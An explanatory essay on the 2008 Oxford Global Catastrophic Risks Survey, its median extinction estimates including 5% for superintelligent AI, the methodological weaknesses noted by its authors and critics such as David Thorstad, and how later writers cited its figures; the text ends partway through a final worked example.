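# David Thorstad's critique of the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey as evidence

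## What the 2008 poll asked and what it found

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford University's philosophy faculty, held a conference on disasters that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, and Nick Bostrom, its director, polled the participants on how likely such disasters were before 2100. They published the results in a five-page technical report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008). The median estimate was 19% for human extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction through superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) cites the 19% as an example of what he calls existential risk pessimism. In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", he argues that leading estimates of existential risk are too high and poorly supported.

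Extinction risk is the probability that the human species dies out within a stated period, here before 2100. Existential risk is broader. Bostrom's definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, also includes outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a permanent world dictatorship could count even if nobody died of it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, extend the term to the collapse of civilisation. The 2008 poll's published figures cover extinction and two lower death tolls, none of which measures existential risk.

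All of the figures are medians. A median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If someone who answered 30% on the AI question had answered 90% instead, the median would still have been 5%.

### The conference

The conference ran from 17 to 20 July at Oxford's Saïd Business School. The organisers wrote on the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), that they wanted to advance knowledge of a neglected area, raise academic interest in it and discuss its common methodological problems. The page had a registration link, which suggests that people other than the invited speakers could attend. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković organised the meeting to bring together contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection they had just edited, according to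 *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a post by IEET, a think tank to which Bostrom belonged.

The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) cover 21 talks. Four were about astronomy: two on asteroids and comets, one on exploding stars and similar threats, and one on the distant future of the universe. Two were about nuclear weapons and two about pandemics and biotechnology. Climate change, AI and molecular manufacturing (a possible future way of building products atom by atom) had one each. Other speakers discussed insurance, social collapse, the loss of ecological diversity and the safety of particle physics experiments. Several discussed how people misjudge catastrophe. James Hughes, for instance, traced habits of religious end-times thinking in modern fears about technology.

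The abstracts show what participants could hear, but not who filled in the form. A speaker may have left it blank, and the abstracts don't list the audience's fields.

### The figures

For each of eight causes, Sandberg and Bostrom report a median at three levels of harm.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
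| Superintelligent AI (total) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars (total) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | n/a | n/a | **19%** |

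A disaster that kills everyone also kills at least a billion people, so a consistent respondent's probabilities never rise from left to right across a row. For wars, the death toll is the total over the whole period, while for pandemics it is the toll of the single biggest one. This helps explain the 98% for a million war deaths, since many small wars could together kill that many people by 2100.

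AI is the only cause with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. For all wars, the median falls from 30% to 4%, and for natural pandemics it falls a hundredfold. Participants probably thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. They could hear that view in a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the journalist Ronald Bailey's summary in Reason's *The End of Humanity*, Yudkowsky argued that a hostile superintelligence would leave nowhere to hide and that humanity would get only one chance to build a friendly one.

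Still, the two medians can be equal even if individuals gave different answers for the two levels. Suppose three people answered 5% and 1%, 5% and 5%, and 8% and 5%. Both medians would be 5%, although two of the three thought that an AI disaster on that scale might leave survivors.

Molecular nanotech weapons tied with AI for the highest extinction estimate, at 5%, and ranked well above it at both lower levels. Sandberg's *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post from four days after the conference, similarly lists the top existential concerns there as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", his label for extinction events that nobody has yet thought of. The low figures for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism also match the talks, since Bailey reported that the speakers on those subjects did not regard either as a threat to the species. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say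 on which day participants completed the form, so there is no way to tell whether the lectures shaped the answers or both reflected what people already believed.

The eight extinction medians invite addition. They sum to 17.58%, which looks reassuringly close to the overall 19%. A stricter calculation treats the causes as independent, so that whether one strikes has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is then

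1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%.

For two arithmetical reasons, the remaining one to three percentage points cannot be read as the participants' allowance for dangers missing from the list.

The risk categories overlap. Nuclear wars fall within all wars, so adding up every row counts them twice; without the separate row for nuclear wars, the sum drops to 16.58%. A war fought with nanotech weapons or an engineered germ would also belong in two rows. The median estimate of extinction risk is higher for nanotech weapons (5%) than for all wars (4%). Some respondents must therefore have counted part of the nanotech danger as something other than war, such as terrorism, unless they answered inconsistently or different people answered the two questions.

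The other reason is that medians need not add up, even when the causes are separate. If one person gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity and pandemics zero, a second gives pandemics 10% and AI zero, and a third gives both zero, the median for each cause is zero but the median of their totals is 10%. Beard and colleagues make a similar point about multiplication. If a group estimates the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it then causes extinction, the product of the two medians can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. So the closeness of 17.58% to 19% doesn't show that the participants reasoned consistently.

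Sandberg and Bostrom write that they did not intend their list to include all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to add their own. Several named totalitarian world government, climate disasters, ecological or resource crises, and unknown threats. Others proposed asteroid impacts, contamination brought back by space probes, physics research and "degradation of quality assurance". The 19% figure covers only extinction, so it would exclude a lasting world tyranny, which might be an existential catastrophe but would leave people alive.

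Respondents also gave policymakers conflicting advice. Some wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that such technologies ended up in the right hands. A single median for each risk does not show this kind of disagreement.

### The authors' own caveats

Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", and they give specific reasons.

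The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey left blank responses out of its median calculations, while acknowledging that some of them might have meant a probability of zero rather than no opinion. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Eleven people receive a question, of whom seven answer 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 30% and four leave it blank. The median of the seven answers is 5%, but if the four blanks meant zero, the median of all eleven is 2%.

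Counting blanks as zeros can lower a median but never raise it, so any error from how blanks were handled makes the published figures too high. The size of the error depends on how many people left each question blank and why, which Sandberg and Bostrom don't report. Different people may also have skipped different questions, in which case each figure in the table describes a slightly different group.

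The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey next names unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more probable when its possible causes are listed separately. Someone might give a low number when asked only for the chance of human extinction, but a higher one after assigning a small probability to each of eight possible causes. The effect depends largely on whether respondents saw the overall question before or after the list. The overall figure comes last in the report's appendix, which follows a different order from the main table. The form may have used the appendix's order, but the report does not confirm this. Measuring the effect would have required a second group who saw only the overall question.

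The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Participants were exposed to vivid examples for up to four days, which could well have raised their estimates. Joseph Cirincione's abstract, for example, describes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan causing an estimated 31 million casualties in the region. The heuristic can also lower estimates, since nobody can recall a case of human extinction, and the poll provides no way to separate the two effects.

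The list ends with "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism", a person's general tendency to expect good or bad outcomes. In a large and mixed group, the two might roughly cancel. There is less reason to expect that here, because people who choose to attend a conference on catastrophe may already be more worried than most.

Sandberg wrote more bluntly on his blog that just having people estimate likelihoods invites cognitive biases, politics and "mixing up probability with concern". In a poll like this one, for example, a respondent who believes that the world neglects a danger may give a high number to express that belief.

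Beard and colleagues raise another problem, which the 2008 report does not mention. Averaging many opinions improves on a single one only if people judge independently, so that their errors cancel, and independence is hard to ensure when people fill in a survey at a conference. Beard and colleagues suggest anonymous, remote participation as a partial remedy.

On 21 July, the day after the conference closed, many of its speakers joined a policy workshop in Oxford that discussed better procedures than the poll's. Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports its recommendation that governments assessing catastrophic risks use methods such as prediction markets, peer review and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Rowe and Beard (2018), in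 *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, class the 2008 poll as simple aggregation, the least structured way of combining opinions.

### What the report leaves out

Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered or what the response rate was. They also do not give the respondents' fields, so a reader cannot tell whether the AI figure came from computer scientists, astronomers, philosophers or interested members of the public. They summarise the task as making a "best guess" at the chance of each type of disaster but do not print the full questions, so it is unknown whether the survey form defined "superintelligent AI" or "human extinction". The University of Oxford's archive lists the peer review status of the *Global catastrophic risks survey* (2008) as "Reviewed (other)", which does not show who checked the work or how.

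The missing head count matters because medians from small groups are unstable. If two more people had joined the seven in the invented example and each answered 15%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%. With several hundred respondents, two more would rarely change the median that much.

There is little evidence outside the report of how many people took the poll. Bailey, whose travel the institute paid for, wrote in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* that a "small, and rather dapper audience" came to the opening session, but he gave no number and was describing only one evening. Rowe and Beard's catalogue of risk estimates lists 170 replies from 550 experts for one later AI survey and 352 respondents for another, but no sample size for the 2008 poll.

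The appendix partly fills the gap by plotting each answer as a grey dot, with small random shifts to keep the dots apart and a bar at the median. Counting the dots for one question would give only a rough minimum for the number of people who answered it, because dots can still overlap. The count would not give the response rate, since people who skipped the question or never handed in the form left no dot.

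## How the poll's figures were used by others

Later writers have cited the 2008 poll's figures to report what its participants believed, listed them alongside other estimates, and used them in calculations. A report that participants gave a median of 19% is true even if they were badly wrong. Comparing listed estimates is misleading unless they measure roughly the same thing over roughly the same period. Calculation requires the most accurate figures, because any error carries over into the result.

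### Reports of belief

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) writes that estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century are "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". In a footnote, he cites the poll's 19% in support, describes the respondents as "mainly academic experts" on global catastrophic risks, and warns that their views may not represent the wider expert community. The 2008 report does not describe the respondents, so "mainly academic" is new information. Bostrom ran the poll with Sandberg and was in a position to know this, but he gives no numbers to support it.

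The footnote gives little support for the word "typical", because the only other figure it cites was assumed rather than estimated. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on the range. He adds that the most reasonable estimate "might be substantially higher or lower", and that perhaps the strongest reason to take the risk seriously is how much humanity could lose.

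Thorstad himself cites the 19% in *High risk, low reward*, an article in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He lists it among "alarmingly high estimates", alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that civilisation collapses by 2100. The three figures are estimates of different outcomes. He does not mention the poll's limitations there.

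This does little harm to his argument, because he grants the high figures to see what follows from them, and needs only that some people believe them. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of ending in extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That is 4v at a risk of 20% per century, about 4.3v at the poll's 19%, and 999v at 0.1%. High risk means that humanity probably won't last long, so there is less future to save. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whatever the risk is, so halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk.

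The poll is weaker evidence for Thorstad's further claim that people often combine high risk estimates with the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Participants in 2008 gave probabilities and some policy advice, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how much the participants valued the distant future.

### Entries in lists

Aird (2020) included the poll's figures in a database of existential risk estimates that he compiled in connection with his work at Convergence Analysis, a research group. Nine rows come from the poll, one for the overall 19% and eight for the extinction medians for each cause. Two of the four estimates in the nanotechnology section are from the poll. Aird labels the figures as medians but does not repeat the poll's own caveats. He warns more generally that he provides little context for most entries and that the estimates are unlikely to be very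 independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers.

The lack of independence matters to anyone who averages the list. In one copy of Aird's database, someone has added columns that convert eight estimates of total risk into yearly rates and weight each estimate for quality. The poll has a weight of 10, the estimate from users of the forecasting site Metaculus has 3, and every other estimate has 1, including the one from Ord's book *The Precipice*. The mean given for the yearly rates, 0.22%, is unweighted. The weighted mean would be about 0.20%, with more than half of the weight on the poll, which is surprising for an informal survey with an unreported number of respondents.

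Aird also thought, though he was not certain, that Beard and colleagues were wrong to state in their appendix that the poll gave no time frame for the individual causes. He was right, since Sandberg and Bostrom write that they asked for the chance of disasters "of different types before 2100". Readers need that end date to compare the 5% for AI with another estimate or convert it into a yearly rate.

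Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, reviewed solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI for economists. Their pandemic section uses four of the poll's figures: a 5% chance that a natural pandemic kills a billion people, a 0.05% chance that one causes extinction, and 10% and 2% for the same outcomes from engineered pandemics. They accurately call the poll an informal survey of conference participants, and they note that Ord's definition of existential risk is slightly broader. Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics roughly matches the poll's 2%, but the poll's figure for natural pandemics is five times Ord's 0.01%.

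Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used the poll in a table of results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. The table lists 5% as the poll's figure for AI twice, first beside a question about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years and then beside a question about extinction. Both figures are correct. The footnotes explain that the first is the poll's median for a billion deaths, which is the same as its figure for extinction.

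A billion people were about an eighth of humanity in 2022, so the thresholds are close. Two smaller differences are that the poll's figure covers all deaths before 2100, with no five-year limit, and that the tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar and the institute used the poll only for AI, leaving out its medians for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and total extinction risk, although the table has a row for each.

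Popular sources have also repeated the figures. In October 2021, Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* article included the 19% estimate and a table of the individual risks. Its editors kept the "grain of salt" caveat but described the participants as experts.

Repeated citation can make the evidence look larger than it is. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum traced their own estimate of about 10% to four sources: the poll, the Stern Review, a 2018 Vox article that cited the poll, and a 2016 report that cited both the poll and the Stern Review. All four therefore relied on the poll or the Stern Review, and the Stern Review's figure was a modelling assumption. The member concluded that the basis for the 10% was "pretty weak".

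### A cost-effectiveness calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked whether preventing the worst biological disasters is good value for money. They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways, and their Model 1 is the poll. They took its medians of 0.05% for natural and 2% for engineered pandemics as the ends of a range and entered them into a formula:

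cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

- C is the cost of protection. The World Bank had estimated that it would take $1.9–3.4 billion a year to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to international standards. From this, Millett and Snyder-Beattie arrived at $250 billion for a century.
- N is the expected number of extinction events in a century, so the poll's 2% becomes 0.02.
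- L is the number of life-years that extinction would cost. Ten billion people in every year for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, would live 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years. The calculation uses 10¹⁶.
- R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. The World Bank suggested at least 20% for ordinary pandemics. For extinction they assumed 1%, because anyone who built a disease to kill everybody would probably design it to defeat medical defences.

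For engineered pandemics, the result is

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year.

The 0.05% for natural pandemics gives $5.

The other two models do not use the poll. Model 2 starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic germs would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of such research. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

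Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which follow a power law in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. If there is one biological attack a year, this pattern implies a 0.000014 chance that it kills more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

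| Model | Extinction events expected per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the 2008 poll | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| 2: laboratory research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| 3: past attacks and wars | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

The poll's 2% is about 140 times the highest figure from Model 3 and 250 times the highest from Model 2. Part of the gap may exist because the other models rely on historical data. As Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out, such data cannot capture future technology that makes advanced bioweapons much easier to build.

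They write that the poll has the advantage of directly measuring the probability they want. But they call its estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable", because the survey did not account for response bias and nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand. Calibrating people means training them until, for example, the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. People can't be trained this way on extinctions, but practice on ordinary questions might have shown which participants tended to overstate risks.

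Model 1 has another weakness, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie do not discuss. The two ends of its range are estimates of different risks, although they look like bounds on a single one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set out to estimate the risk of extinction from bioweapons, so the figure for natural pandemics is irrelevant. The poll's only relevant figure is 2%, with no range around it.

If future generations count in full, the conclusion of "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" holds without the poll. Even the worst result from Model 2, $1,600 per life-year, is far below the paper's figure of $250,000 or more for preventing smaller biological disasters. With 10¹⁶ future life-years at stake, almost no plausible change in the probability of extinction would reverse the conclusion.

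The poll becomes decisive when they apply a discount rate, which makes benefits count for less the later they arrive. With discounting, only the poll-based Model 1 gives a cost below $100,000 per life-year, which they treat as a reasonable price for healthcare in rich countries. They accept that ordinary healthcare is the better purchase under the other two models. At a 5% discount rate, the poll's 2% risk gives a cost of $1,300 per life-year, so the true risk could be 77 times lower before the cost reached $100,000. That margin is wide, but Model 3's highest risk estimate is 140 times lower than the poll's.

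Millett and Snyder-Beattie are less cautious about Model 1 by the end of their article. In their results, they estimate that a life-year costs tens of dollars and call 12 cents and $1,600 outliers. In their conclusions, they give a likely range of 10 cents to tens of dollars, which now starts at about the low outlier, taken from the poll, and leaves out the high one.

### Yearly rates and the Stern Review

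Millett and Snyder-Beattie treated the poll's figure as the risk for a whole century, although the period from 2008 to 2100 is only about 92 years. This barely matters, since 2% over 92 years is equivalent to 2.2% over 100. To compare the poll with yearly estimates, suppose that the chance of extinction is the same number p every year. Humanity then survives 92 years with probability (1 − p)⁹². For the poll's 19%, this must equal 0.81, so

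p = 1 − 0.81^(1/92) ≈ 0.23% a year.

The same method gives about 0.022% a year for engineered pandemics and 0.056% for AI.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption here. Superintelligent AI and molecular nanotech weapons did not exist in 2008, so participants who feared them presumably expected most of the danger in later decades. At a constant rate, the poll implies a remaining risk of about 15.6% for the 74 years to 2100, because humanity has already survived 18 years of the risk. If nearly all of the danger lies late in the century, the remaining risk is still close to 19%.

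Confusing yearly figures with century figures causes much larger errors. Aird's database gives 8 × 10⁻⁵ as the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's yearly range for a catastrophe from a global pandemic, but that is their figure for a century. Their yearly figure is a hundred times lower.

The poll's 0.23% a year is a little more than twice the Stern Review's 0.1%, but the two numbers differ in kind. The Stern Review used its figure in discounting the harms of climate change. It rejected valuing people's welfare less merely because they will live later, but its model included the 0.1% to allow for the possibility that nobody will be alive to benefit.

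*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman 2016) describes how this assumption came to be presented as an estimate. In a 2016 report, the Global Priorities Project, a research group, wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. In a highlighted passage, the group called the number an "estimate" and concluded that, if it was correct, the average person was over five times likelier to die in human extinction than in a road accident. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison. After a critic on Tumblr objected, the group published a correction and the magazine amended its article, though the magazine's correction note gave the figure as ".01" instead of 0.1%.

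The poll's participants, by contrast, were giving estimates, however casual, so of the two numbers, only the poll's is evidence of what anyone thought the risk was. Bostrom and the forum member put the numbers side by side, which makes them seem like a range of 10–20% from independent sources.

### Citations in 2025 and 2026

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes Thorstad's criticism that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. He responds that Ord's overall figure is similar to the poll's 19%, which he describes as coming from a survey of "global catastrophic risk experts", but adds that both figures are subjective.

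This comparison gives Ord little support. The totals are close, but the estimates for individual risks differ. Ord puts AI at 10%, twice the poll's figure, and nuclear war at 0.1%, a tenth of the poll's. The poll's participants gave nanotech weapons alone 5%, while Ord gives 2% to a group of other man-made risks that includes nanotechnology. Ord's estimates also include existential catastrophes short of extinction and cover a period that starts 12 years later. A similar total also doesn't answer a criticism of two particular estimates, especially since the poll has no figure for climate change.

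Other recent authors use newer sources. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers to summarise expert opinion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) takes its figures for total extinction risk from Ord and from Metaculus, whose users' mean estimate of the risk by 2100 was 5% as of March 2026.

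*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by three economists in Taiwan, does not cite the poll, although it collects subjective estimates of extinction risk. It converts them into yearly rates of between about 0.07% and 1.5%, a range that would include the poll's 0.23%.

Judging by these examples, it is unfair to call the poll "over-cited" if the complaint is about how often it appears. Most of the writers who use it call it informal or subjective, and recent work on AI often doesn't use it. The complaint is fairer when someone gives the poll ten times the weight of other estimates or uses its total to defend Ord's total.

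## Thorstad's objection and the replies to it

Thorstad does not seem to have written a critique specifically of the 2008 poll. He gives it only one sentence in "High risk, low reward". He comes closer to judging it in Part 12 of his blog series, which reviews Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of biological risk, one of which comes from the poll. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) concludes that many of the estimates are orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and that even these lower estimates have little credible support.

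The complaint about lack of support applies to the poll, because its report gives no reasoning for any figure, but the comparison of sizes does not apply. The poll's 2% for extinction by an engineered pandemic is more than half of Ord's 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe, while the highest figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie reached by other methods is about 240 times lower than Ord's. A case against the poll therefore has to rest on Thorstad's general argument about risk estimates and on other people's criticisms.

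### The argument of the series

Thorstad's series "Exaggerating the risks" first covered climate change, then a report by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, and turned to biological risk in Part 9. Part 13, dated 29 December 2023, discusses *The Precipice*, in which Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over roughly the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Thorstad goes through Ord's chapter and asks at each point how the facts support the number.

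Ord describes an experiment that made bird flu transmissible between mammals, and a series of laboratory escapes. He concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for germs that could cause a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu or worse. Thorstad answers that nobody thinks pandemics like the 1918 flu pose a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe. He adds that a thousand-page risk assessment for the US government never mentioned existential risk, and that the worst outcome it modelled was 80 million deaths.

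The chapter also covers the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and stockpiles of smallpox and plague. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how far the programme fell short. An expert he quotes judged that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. Ord suggests that states might develop a germ that threatens all of humanity as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim, and that Ord's single sentence is not enough to establish the claim. Ord then asks what will happen when a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas, is able to create a pandemic. Thorstad replies that asking this gives no reason to think such a group will ever be able to.

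Both sides accept most of these facts. Thorstad objects that Ord never connects them to his estimate of 1 in 30 by showing who could make such a germ and how it would end or permanently cripple civilisation. He writes that he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. Some told him that the details were too dangerous to share, and turned down his suggestion of sharing them with a government health agency or the CIA. The secrecy may be justified, but outsiders can't check the estimate without those details.

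Thorstad thinks argument is needed even more because probabilities can be very small. He notes that effective altruists often stress that there could be 10²⁰ or even 10⁵⁰ future people, but not that a risk can be as low as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰. Someone who knows little about a danger may feel that 1% is a cautious guess, but if the true figure is one in a billion, that guess is ten million times too high.

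Steven Byrnes objected to some of this reasoning in a comment on a forum copy of Part 13. Thorstad had written that nobody believes 10,000 reruns of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Byrnes answered that the relevant test is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill most of the people they infect. He also argued that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than today's, and that nobody can have data on it yet. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the copy, replied that present evidence still helps. For example, one could study how the number of laboratory accidents changes as DNA sequencing gets cheaper. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

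Byrnes's point about missing data applies strongly to the poll, since its two highest extinction medians are for nanotech weapons and superintelligent AI, neither of which existed in 2008. If only historical data counted, no estimate of such a risk could meet the standard. But Thorstad asks only for an argument detailed enough for others to examine, and the poll does not include that either.

### Why 1% would still be frightening

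Thorstad shares much of the moral outlook of the people he criticises. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) writes that he accepts or is sympathetic to maximising expected value and to "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can outweigh a certain, modest benefit. He therefore can't dismiss a small risk of extinction as too unlikely to matter. In a comment under the post, he says that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own. He adds that people who want to resist the focus on existential risk should usually argue that the risk is a fair bit lower than that.

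A critique of the poll would therefore have to show a very large error. The 19% would have to be 19 times too high for the true risk to be 1%. Even if the participants had overstated the danger fivefold, the risk would still be 3.8%, which on Thorstad's own account should alarm people. Unpacking bias or the handling of blank answers would need to have a very large effect to make that much difference, though self-selection could more easily do so.

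### Who answered

People chose whether to attend the conference and then whether to fill in the survey, and both choices could depend on how worried they were. Suppose that 1,000 researchers know something about catastrophic risks, and that 200 of them put the chance of extinction at 20% while the other 800 put it at 1%. If half of the worried group and a tenth of the others attend a conference, the audience has 100 worried people and 80 unworried ones. Its median estimate is 20%, although the median for all 1,000 researchers is 1%. Getting every attendee to fill in the survey would not help, because the audience is already skewed.

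That error is as large as Thorstad's objection requires, but nobody knows whether the real audience was that skewed. Sandberg and Bostrom published no answers from a comparison group, such as specialists in the same fields who did not attend the conference.

In a 2010 online discussion of the poll, one commenter gave a reason to take the AI figure more seriously. The commenter wrote that most attendees were not "AI types" but experts on subjects such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and cost-benefit analysis, and found it interesting that their median estimate for AI was still more than a quarter of their median for total risk. The lecture programme fits this description, and an astronomer who came to talk about comets had no career reason to exaggerate the danger from AI.

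This weakens the suspicion that the 5% came from people whose careers depended on AI risk. It doesn't remove the selection effect, because asteroid specialists who attend a conference on catastrophe may be more worried about every risk than those who don't. Also, the less the participants knew about AI, the weaker their estimates are as evidence about it. "More than a quarter" is only a loose comparison, since the medians for individual risks need not sum to the median for overall risk.

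The same commenter pointed out that unpacking bias could have raised the estimates while "knowledge effects" lowered them. Someone who had never followed the arguments about AI, for example, might well have given AI risk a low number for that reason alone. But the two biases cancel only if they are about equally strong, and the poll doesn't measure either. This uncertainty is a reason to put wide error bars on both sides of 5%, and critics should not assume that every flaw made the figures too high.

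The commenter also noticed that the poll did not ask how likely superintelligent AI was to arrive by 2100. One respondent could reach 5% by giving a 10% chance that it arrives and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone, while another could reach it by giving a 50% chance of arrival and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. If both became certain that superintelligence was coming, the first would have to raise the estimate to 50% and the second only to 10%. Because the poll did not collect these separate probabilities, nobody can update its 5% in light of later progress in AI.

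### Numbers without reasons

The poll's estimate for natural pandemics can be compared with at least some outside evidence. Humanity and similar species have lasted a long time, so the natural risk of extinction must have been low. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Ord uses a ceiling of 1 in 2,000 per century for pandemics, based on the fossil record. The median "best guess" in the poll was 0.05%, which equals Ord's upper limit. Thorstad considers even Ord's own estimate of 1 in 10,000 unsupported, and notes that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal, a rat on Christmas Island. Participants may have thought that crowded cities and air travel had raised the risk since prehistoric times, or that medicine had lowered it, but the poll's report doesn't record either view.

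No such check exists for the top of the table, where another kind of error may be at work. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies an idea called the optimizer's curse to existential risk. When people rank options by uncertain estimates, the ones that come out on top tend to be those whose errors happened to be upward, and the most uncertain options benefit most. Suppose that eight risks are all really 0.1%, and that each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. The chance that at least one of the eight is ten times too high is

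1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 96%.

A reader who looks for the biggest danger on the list will then almost always find a "1%" risk that is really 0.1%, even though the errors were not biased upwards overall. Taking the median of many people's answers does not remove the errors they share.

In the poll, the highest extinction medians belong to the two technologies about which participants had the least evidence. The optimizer's curse would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if new technologies were in fact the most dangerous. The nanotechnology estimate is the more doubtful of the two. In his 2023 outline of the series, Thorstad planned to discuss old arguments that "have not aged well", among them early attempts to base predictions of runaway AI progress on self-replicating nanotechnology. He was not writing about nanotech weapons, and 74 years remain in the period the poll covers. Still, a 5%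 chance of extinction from such weapons, higher than the estimate for all wars, is hard to defend without an account of how anyone would build them.

Other researchers have criticised the field's numbers independently of Thorstad. Beard and colleagues end their review of methods by calling for a more critical approach to quantified claims about existential risk. They also favour structured ways of consulting experts. Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a broader criticism in *Democratising Risk*. One of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had run the poll. The book version asks scholars to state the moral and empirical assumptions behind their risk analyses, learn from risk assessment in other fields, and bring in a wider range of approaches. The poll does badly on the first of these, since its report does not even show what participants took "superintelligent AI" to mean. Harford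 (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*, joking that anyone who finds it too hard to keep track of all the considerations can "just make up a number".

### Whether a weak poll means a low risk

Discrediting an estimate does not show that the truth is lower. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that this is a dangerous century, with a 20% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that it is a safe one, with a risk of 0.1%. Their overall estimate is

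0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%.

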